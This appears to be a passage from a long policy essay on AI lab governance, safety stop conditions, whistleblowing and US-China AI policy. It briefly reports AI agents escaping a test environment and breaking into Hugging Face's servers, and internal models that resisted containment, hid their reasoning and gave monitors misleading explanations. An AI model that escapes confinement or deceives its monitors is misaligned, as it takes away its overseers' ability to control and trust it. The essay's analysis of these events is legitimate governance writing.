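When Anthropic filed, the four serving trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees are sensible people to choose directors, but they might find it hard to overrule Anthropic's experts about a particular model. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own class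 of stock, which lets them vote only on limited matters.

The founders' special share protects them from investors, but their own financial interests could still influence their decisions. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the expected valuation. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them about $4 billion. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. A dispute among the founders over safety could therefore let investors decide some matters.

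The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover, and the trust would keep its power to elect a majority. Until then, the founders also influence how the board is chosen. Because the trust controls most of the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

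Anthropic's listing gives outside investors few formal powers, but it adds informal pressure because the share price can now reflect a delay the same day. Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public benefit status. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first trading day. A lower share price would reduce the value of their remaining shares and make recruiting harder.

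### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls it and owns 26% of it. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them as long as it holds a special class of stock. A stock market listing wouldn't change this by itself, so new shareholders couldn't install a board that favoured faster releases.

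The agreement also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, explains that OpenAI's directors must consider only the charitable mission when deciding safety and security issues. Anthropic's directors have to weigh safety against stockholders' interests, so OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper.

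Before the committee acts, however, an internal group assesses a model's risks, and then Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee would have to overrule that decision to block a release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

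OpenAI has tried to keep some distance between the foundation's board and the company's board. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government, joined that board and the committee in September 2026 but has no vote on the company's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation still has a strong financial interest in the company, and if OpenAI listed its shares, everyone could see how much a veto had cost the foundation.

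| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing directors | The trust elects four of seven, and the founders' share normally decides the other three | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Removing directors | The trust can remove the four it elects | The foundation can remove any of them |
| Stopping a release | Management decides, under the board's supervision | The chief executive decides, but the foundation's safety committee can halt the release |
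| Public shareholders after a listing | They normally can't affect the outcome of a vote | They couldn't appoint directors |
| What could end the arrangement | Founders and employees can overrule the trust, in Mowshowitz's reading | The foundation could give up its special stock |

OpenAI has the clearer veto, while Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business. But legal power may not be enough in either company. OpenAI's board was entitled to fire Altman in 2023, but he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him then left. This shows that people without a vote can reverse a board's decision. It did not test a stop condition, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, had led to the dismissal.

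### Employees as a check

Employees see new models before outsiders do, know how carefully colleagues tested them, and are hard to replace. They can object, refuse to work on a project, or leave. But they don't always use this influence to restrain executives, as the events of 2023 showed, and many own shares that lose value if a delay hurts the company.

Criticism can also be risky for staff. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The researchers then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" and that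 the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to preserve the ability to monitor AI systems, and according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

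OpenAI hasn't said specifically what the researchers did, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both may be partly true, because the researchers could have broken a confidentiality rule while doing work that OpenAI wanted done. Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about them has already made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. Outside evaluators rely on staff to explain what they are looking at, and employees who don't know what they may share will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

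Other employees left by choice. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. Such resignations attract public attention, but they also remove people who might have objected to the next decision from inside the company.

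*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources described the internal debates. They said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or invented misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

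OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its recent training delay. Neither reply contradicts the employees' account of the models. It's hard to know how widespread their doubts are, since two dozen anonymous sources are few among thousands of staff. But Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter on pacing in July.

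Some of the people Mills spoke to suggested keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, involved unreleased models. A company can also use an internal model to speed up its research, so it could obey a condition on releases without slowing down in the race. OpenAI's agreement spells out its safety committee's power to halt releases, but that power may not help much if the danger comes from internal use.

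### What whistleblower law covers

In 2024, current and former employees of frontier companies published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated.

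California has since filled part of this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees for reporting a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the authority to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the company's response.

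The act's special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem while training a model may not qualify, although California's general law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the authorities. The act also doesn't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It therefore probably wouldn't protect communications with METR like those in the OpenAI dispute, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

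Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee can report a company that ignores its own stop condition. But the company can weaken the condition first, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. An employee who objects to the weaker version then has no breach to report, and would have to show reasonable grounds for believing the danger itself was catastrophic.

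Anthropic's listing gives its staff some further protection. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, which could include lying to investors about safety. The European Union's whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. In the United States, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, which would also protect contractors and people who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken.

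## How allies take up an argument and drop its conditions

Boards, staff and whistleblower laws can protect a stop condition inside one company. But the argument for being at the front also spreads outside it, among investors, officials, researchers and campaigners who have their own reasons for wanting a particular company or country to lead. Many of them accept the goal of being ahead but not the aim of using that lead to slow down when needed, so the condition can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

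### How a condition gets lost

A safety advocate might want a careful developer to lead and to slow down if tests reveal a serious danger. An investor wants the same developer to lead because leading is profitable, and a defence official wants it to lead because a hostile country might lead instead. If the three write a joint statement, they will include only the belief they share, that the developer should lead, and leave out the advocate's condition about slowing down. All three can be sincere, and the advocate may even count the statement as a partial success.

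The more often an argument is repeated, the more likely its conditions are to be lost, because they are longer and duller than slogans. If each person who hears a condition has an 80% chance of passing it on with the argument, only about a third of the versions will still include it after five retellings. The 80% is invented, but dropped conditions tend not to return, because someone who has heard only the short version can't restore what is missing.

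Timing is probably the main reason allies drop the condition. Being ahead brings them revenue or security right away, while the condition requires nothing of them until the danger appears. They can agree to it in good faith and learn what they must give up only years later, after the advocates have given their support.

OpenAI began with an argument of this kind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. In a November email that OpenAI later published, he set out a condition: the planned bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.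 The rule would have covered releases but not development, and the board would have consisted of Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders elected by the board.

OpenAI's founders agreed more about Google than about what should happen if OpenAI succeeded. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that Musk thought it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won. By 2017, OpenAI executives were worried that Musk "could become a dictator", according to Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026). Musk later sued OpenAI for betraying its founding mission. Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a jury rejected his claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits, so the trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had broken its early promises.

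### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle proposed the best-known theory of such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American states made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they removed the legal competition for a day. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that social regulation lasts when two distinct groups like these both demand it.

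Bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They want a ban on Sunday sales but wouldn't support one on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups were pleased, and so were the producers of dirty coal, since plants now gained less by switching to cleaner coal.

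Yandle applied the theory to AI in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license AI systems and could revoke the licences. Yandle saw a moral appeal in this but also a possible commercial motive, because OpenAI could help write the standards that later competitors would have to meet. He left open whether Altman was being altruistic.

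Yandle's theory fits licensing well, since an established developer can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer. But a licence that an agency can withdraw also gives an outside body the power to stop a developer, and it would work whatever Altman's motives were. When a rule has a bootlegger among its supporters, that is a reason to check its details, especially whether it would slow the company asking for it. Yandle's warning signs include exemptions for existing producers and stricter standards for new ones. The capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 look better by this test because they would bind OpenAI too, though a common limit could also help today's leaders keep their lead.

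The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory fits safety-first racing less neatly. Baptists get closed bars as soon as the law takes effect, whereas safety advocates who support a leading developer get the lead first and the slowdown later, if at all. Bootleggers also benefit when Baptists enforce the closures, but an investor in an AI company gains little when someone enforces its stop condition. If rules last when two groups demand them, the demand to be ahead would survive without its stop condition, because the advocates are often the only group demanding that condition.

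The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that alliances between industry and advocates need not be cynical. In AI the same people can play both roles, as Anthropic's founders do.

*Bootleggers & Baptists*, a 2018 working paper from George Washington University, applied Yandle's theory to deregulation and found that the winning moral arguments varied greatly between administrations. An AI company could therefore appeal to safety under one president and national strength under the next while asking for much the same things.

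### Tegmark's two camps

In October 2025 Max Tegmark tried to break up an alliance that he thought hid a basic disagreement. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) divided people concerned about AI safety into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They usually argue that capitalism, China or weak regulation makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country had better build it first. People in Camp B oppose the race because it could lead to extinction, loss of control or tyranny.

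Tegmark's main evidence was two public statements. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had all signed the first, a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The second, from 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it could be done safely and the public wanted it. Tegmark offered it to the chief executives of all the American frontier companies, and none signed. One commenter welcomed the split as the end of a "conflationary alliance" of people who wanted to prevent superintelligence, at least for now, and people who didn't.

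The statements show that people can agree about a danger without committing to a particular response. But Tegmark's division does not account for stop conditions. A developer who would stop after a specified test result belongs in Camp A, along with one who would never stop. One commenter complained that Tegmark had ignored a third position, to try hard for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and not ask a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Another imagined an Anthropic employee who took the company's own pessimistic scenario seriously. That person could reasonably sign the 2025 statement without joining either camp.

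An informal poll on LessWrong suggests that such conditional views are common. Voters gave the strongest support to a global pause and almost none to a unilateral one, and they strongly opposed never building AGI. Only about 30 people voted, so the exact proportions mean little. Still, their answers depended on what other developers would do and how long the halt would last, and sorting people into two camps leaves out both conditions.

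People may also refuse to sign for different reasons. One OpenAI employee declined because "superintelligence" had no agreed definition and a ban might drive development into secrecy. Someone at another leading company told Tegmark that he would have signed if not for the effect on his career.

Several commenters feared that naming two sides would entrench them. They pointed to climate change in the United States, where opinion became a matter of political identity and some people grew more sceptical as the evidence accumulated. Others doubted that the comparison applied to AI. If it does, polarisation would be especially bad for stop conditions, which work only if people who favour going ahead are willing to change their minds when the evidence changes.

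Camp B is also a coalition, in which some members never want anyone to build superintelligence and others only want to wait until it is safe. Both groups want the same moratorium today, but allies could drop the condition "until it is safe" just as they can drop "slow down when needed". Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a wider movement against AI that is even more mixed, with worries about copyright, children, jobs and religion. A law protecting children from chatbots could satisfy many of these allies without affecting frontier development.

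### Plan 1 and Plan 2

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on LessWrong, proposes sorting people by what they work on. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. A person can work on one and support the other, so the scheme covers most of the views that Tegmark's camps leave out. The post claims that Plan 2 gets far more money, so an extra donation may do more good in Plan 1 even if the donor has more hope for Plan 2.

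The post also claims that some people work on Plan 2 because they sincerely want to help humanity, while others want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. The two groups belong to the same communities, and according to the post, the sincere people gradually absorb the others' reluctance to support a slowdown. If so, a stop condition could disappear without any joint statement or negotiation, because people rarely hear their colleagues mention it.

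This is one writer's impression, and the post offers no data for it. One commenter doubted that there were any sincere believers, while another knew people who had followed every step of the argument that alignment is very hard and honestly found it unconvincing. The second commenter also listed ten biases that might draw people to Plan 2, including a desire for wealth, importance and some control over large events, but thought that honest reasons and biases usually coexist in the same person. That seems right, so sorting people by their motives won't help outsiders much. It is more useful to ask people what result would make them stop, and whether they will publicly support others trying to arrange a slowdown.

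Working on Plan 2 can weaken Plan 1 even when everyone involved is sincere. As one commenter pointed out, companies that want to race can point to the experts doing technical safety work and ask why they aren't calling for a pause if the danger is so great. Those experts can answer by saying publicly they would prefer to slow down, as more than a thousand employees of frontier developers did in a July 2026 letter.

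### Did the warnings speed up AI?

If allies can take up only half of an argument, the people who first warned about powerful AI may have helped to create it. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the strongest version of this charge in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, arguing that advocates spread the belief that superintelligence was achievable and immensely powerful. In this account, ambitious people accepted that belief and decided to build superintelligence, advocates helped them with money and recruits, and competition between the resulting companies made everyone go faster.

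There is good evidence that the warnings reached the founders. DeepMind's first investor, Peter Thiel, had donated to the institute of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most influential writers on the dangers of AI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of the institute's events. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring a DeepMind cofounder and helping to connect the company with Thiel. Musk and Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, and within months they were among OpenAI's founders.

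Altman has confirmed part of this story. In February 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and had been "critical in the decision to start openai", as quoted by Smoking Robot (2023). Altman was answering a critic and may have been enjoying the irony. His email of May 2015 is better evidence because he wrote it before the dispute began. In it he went directly from asking whether anyone could stop AI to proposing a plan for building it.

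Advocates also supplied money and people. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, received a seat on OpenAI's board. Anthropic later got $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose chief executive was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. From 2015 the movement invited the leaders of AI companies to speak and recruit at its conferences. Landau-Taylor says a substantial fraction of the companies' top researchers came from this circle, but gives no count.

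Showing that all this made AI arrive sooner is much harder, because that depends on what would have happened otherwise. Musk told the court in 2026 that Google already had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On that account, somebody would have built powerful AI anyway. But part of Google's strength was DeepMind, which had received early money from Yudkowsky's circle, so Google's position in 2015 doesn't show what would have happened without the warnings.

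A dominant Google might also have moved more slowly than one with rivals. OpenAI's rush to beat Anthropic's chatbot in 2022 is probably the best single piece of evidence for Landau-Taylor's view, since founders of both companies had cited safety as a reason for starting them. But chips were improving, and any rich competitor could copy scaling once it had worked for one company. A speed-up of a few years is plausible, but nobody can measure it.

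Even a large speed-up would not prove that the warnings did more harm than good, because they also drew people into safety research. As a rough illustration, suppose that advanced AI would have arrived T years after the warnings began, that they brought it forward by a years, and that they multiplied the amount of safety research done each year by m. The total done before advanced AI arrives is then larger than it would have been if

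m > T ÷ (T − a).

If T is 20 and a is 5, safety research needs to grow by only a third. The warnings very likely led to that much growth, since so few people had worked on the problem before. But the formula covers only the total amount of research, and a race also makes developers less willing to wait for the results.

Landau-Taylor also doubts the value of delay. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so a delay of five or ten years could leave a less competent government in charge when superintelligence arrives. This argument leaves out the main reason many advocates want more time, which is technical alignment research. Research results accumulate even while governments decline, so a delay can help as long as the research is making real progress.

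His most damaging evidence is that two leaders of Yudkowsky's community, including the head of Yudkowsky's institute, told him in 2013, when he asked, that it was entirely plausible their campaign could inspire people to speed up AI. Neither argued that the benefits would outweigh this risk. This is one man's recollection of private conversations. He also concedes that he and others had imagined a race against foreign projects, whereas the first race was between American companies.

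Landau-Taylor predicted that the same thing would happen with governments. If advocates convince the United States government that AI is decisive and too dangerous for private companies, he expects the government to develop AI for the military instead of stopping it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised claims about AI, thinks something similar has already happened. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the warnings gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who faults advocates for expecting politicians to respond sensibly to carefully constructed arguments.

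Marcus argues in part that advocates oversold the technology. That claim has become hard to maintain now that Anthropic has announced that it has met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. His political point doesn't depend on that claim, because an official who believes AI will decide wars has a reason to want it whether or not the belief is true. But officials could also see ChatGPT's success and China's progress for themselves, so the warnings are only partly responsible for their interest in AI.

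### When a condition survives

Landau-Taylor thinks opportunists could exploit the safety movement because it had no agreed policy and no way to police its members. The movement's name is a small example. Campaigners with other concerns adopted the term "AI safety", so the original advocates switched to "AI alignment", which outsiders then adopted too. The switch didn't help because anyone could use the new name without accepting any conditions.

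Advocates' main power over an ally is the threat to withdraw their support. An ally who cares only about its own interests will keep a costly condition if

d × w × V > C,

where V is the value of the advocates' support to the ally, C is the cost of obeying the condition, d is the chance that the advocates notice a breach, and w is the chance that they then walk away. Suppose V is 10 and C is 3. If advocates would notice a breach nine times out of ten and leave half the time, the ally expects to lose 4.5 by breaking the condition, so it complies. If the condition is so vague that they would notice only four breaches in ten, the expected loss falls to 2 and the ally breaks it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they help to explain which safeguards matter.

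Written stop conditions raise d if they name a recognisable event. The wording in Altman's 2015 email, "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", does not name one. Putting the condition in the joint statement also forces allies to accept or reject it at the start, when the advocates can still withhold their support.

Separate funding raises w, because people whose salaries or shares depend on an ally will find it harder to leave. But it doesn't keep V high. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was a large gift to OpenAI in 2017, but is less than a thousandth of the $40 billion round SoftBank later led. Advocates therefore have the most influence over a company early on, and should secure their conditions then.

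Advocates must also be ready to oppose their allies in public. Thiel once funded Yudkowsky's institute but has since suggested that the Antichrist would be a Luddite like "Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer*. Thiel may never have accepted any condition, since Yudkowsky himself at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, according to Hagey. An open disagreement at least shows everyone that the two no longer want the same thing. If allies keep their disagreements private, officials may assume that every supporter of "be ahead" also supports the condition, or that none do.

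Public opposition is risky for employees. To reduce the risk, Tegmark suggested that company staff pledge to sign the 2025 statement only if a set number of colleagues, such as five or ten, signed too. The OpenAI employee who had declined to sign encouraged others to sign and didn't believe they would suffer for it. Other commenters replied that nobody could guarantee this for the future. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers a year later, whatever the reason, probably made such assurances harder to believe.

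Advocates who break with every imperfect ally may end up with no influence, since Yandle thought that neither moral appeals nor money alone could win durable regulation. They would do better to decide in advance which few conditions are worth ending an alliance over.

If C is greater than V, advocates can't make the ally comply, even if they notice every breach and always withdraw their support. A frontier developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power and faces a pause of several years is probably in this situation. It could lose the goodwill of every safety advocate and still do better by continuing, unless a government or an agreement with its rivals made continuing worse for it than stopping.

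## The race with China and economic growth in US policy

A government could give AI developers stronger reasons to keep a stop condition than to break it. In Washington, anyone who proposes this has to answer an argument that predates ChatGPT, that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI. The full argument is a safety-first strategy for a country, in which a careful nation leads so that it has time to slow down if the technology becomes dangerous. Between 2021 and 2025, American officials built their policy on leading and left out slowing down. They also gained a second reason to lead as AI investment became important to economic growth.

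### From two generations to as much as possible

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fear of losing an AI race back to 2017, when China's government announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. American companies soon used this fear to their advantage. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch. In 2018, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after a political consultancy misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

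In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, warned in its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commission wanted the government to raise non-defence research funding to $32 billion a year by 2026, restrict exports of chipmaking equipment together with its allies, and keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

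The commissioners also asked for "justified confidence" in AI systems, better testing at the Pentagon, a public statement that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and talks with rivals about how AI affects crises. But they mostly used "confidence" to mean reliability. They reasoned that if systems often failed, leaders wouldn't adopt them and Congress wouldn't fund them. Their executive summary doesn't mention any circumstance in which the United States should develop AI more slowly.

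In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country needed "as large of a lead as possible". The earlier goal specified roughly how large the lead should be, so the government could give up anything beyond that to work on safety. If a larger lead is always better, the government never has any lead it thinks it can spare for safety.

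Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Biden administration announced its controls on chips. According to *High Technology Competition*, they banned sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and restricted Americans from helping Chinese companies develop chips. They also covered foreign-made products that relied on American technology. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could no longer sell its A100 and H100 in China.

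People worried about catastrophic risk helped shape this policy. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, names Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan as officials behind the controls. Matheny had studied existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and served on Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy, an early donor to OpenAI, supported two of the research centres that shaped the administration's thinking. Under a new name, it is also Transformer's main funder, so the article's criticism runs against its publisher's interests.

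The controls made sense under a safety-first strategy because they could lengthen the US lead without speeding up American development. But they slow only China, and they don't commit the United States to using the extra time for safety. Officials who simply wanted to beat China could support them just as easily.

### A lead to cash in

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would let democracies "cash in" parts of it to get safety right. When AI began to improve itself rapidly, they might have to delay by six months or move a large fraction of their computing power from capabilities to alignment research. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this, but expected the United States to race ahead with no margin for safety if its lead were only two months.

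Aschenbrenner thought a lead was perhaps the only hope because he considered a treaty unrealistic. In his view, any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign one would also see what it could gain by breaking it. He explained how the lead could be used and suggested using roughly six months of it, but he didn't say what discovery should start those six months.

In a more memorable passage, Aschenbrenner compared a lead in superintelligence to the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people. A lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, he wrote, and "the United States must win". An official who believed this had an obvious reason to build data centres at once, while the six-month delay was only a future possibility. Aschenbrenner then started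 a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, now manages over $1.5 billion. He now profits from the part of his argument that governments like best, though that doesn't show he was insincere.

Amodei's entente essay came out four months after Aschenbrenner's series. Like the series, it supported chip controls, gave a military reason for leading, and set no threshold for slowing down. In January 2025, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Donald Trump, made this case to the incoming administration in The Wall Street Journal. *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025) argued that Trump could establish "a historic advantage" for the free world through active development and strong export controls.

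In an interview soon afterwards with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology, Amodei discussed the objection that safety legislation would let China jump ahead. He called it "absolutely correct", but wanted both a lead and safety measures. His view is coherent if export controls give the US a large enough lead that safety rules can slow its developers without China overtaking them. It also concedes a lot to opponents of safety legislation, because a lawmaker who hears that their objection is correct may adopt the controls now and postpone the safety rules.

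### Winning by selling

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, and Amodei each took DeepSeek's success as support for a policy he already favoured. Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Amodei thought DeepSeek's progress made export controls even more important.

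The Biden and Trump administrations disagreed partly because they had different ideas of winning. Biden's officials increasingly saw AGI as the race's finish line, so it made sense to deny China the chips to reach it. Several of Trump's advisers didn't believe AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of AGI arriving soon as harmful and "effectively proven wrong". That judgement looks much weaker since Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Without a finish line, Trump's officials needed another measure of success, and they chose market share. For Sacks, winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack" of chips, cloud services and models.

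Competition with China also became an argument against chip controls. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a stronger reason to build its own. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the rules had previously permitted, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The sales might keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those developers the computing power they most lack.

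A race for market share also leaves no room for delay, because a company that holds back a product for three months can lose customers on the first day, and some won't come back. In a capability race, a country six months ahead can wait three months and still be ahead.

Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. It called for removing regulatory barriers, building data centres faster, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up government purchases of AI and exporting the whole American technology stack. It also kept some of the safety agenda, recommending research on making AI systems interpretable and controllable, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and better enforcement of chip controls. It did not identify any finding that would make the United States slow down. By the test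 for capture, the plan used the danger of losing the lead mainly to promote growth and exports.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had advised President Obama, calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of the US economy but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025, and that without them the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. These figures probably overstate AI's contribution, because the category includes ordinary computers and software, and because the United States imports many of its chips and servers, which don't count as American output. Furman also pointed out that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, which would have helped other industries.

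Even a much smaller share would affect how a government thinks about pacing. During a six-month halt at the frontier, builders would still finish the data centres already under way, but investors who expected more halts would finance fewer new ones. A president would see the effect on growth long before anyone could show that the halt had prevented a disaster. A government can defend its reluctance to halt more easily in public by citing competition with China than by citing the need for investment.

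OpenAI used the race with China to support a wide range of requests in its comments on the administration's planned Action Plan. The comments mentioned China more than 30 times and, by Transformer's reading, in connection with every proposal. OpenAI cited the race as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI, and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. Chinese competition may well be relevant to data centres, but it is less clear why it should determine what American companies owe American writers.

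### Against state laws

Companies and investors used the China argument most effectively against California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test these models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban would have been a legal stop condition that developers couldn't rewrite.

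The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI also opposed it, arguing that rules with such consequences for American competitiveness should come from the federal government. After winning amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated reason was that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how risky their uses were, so it is unclear how much the warnings about China contributed.

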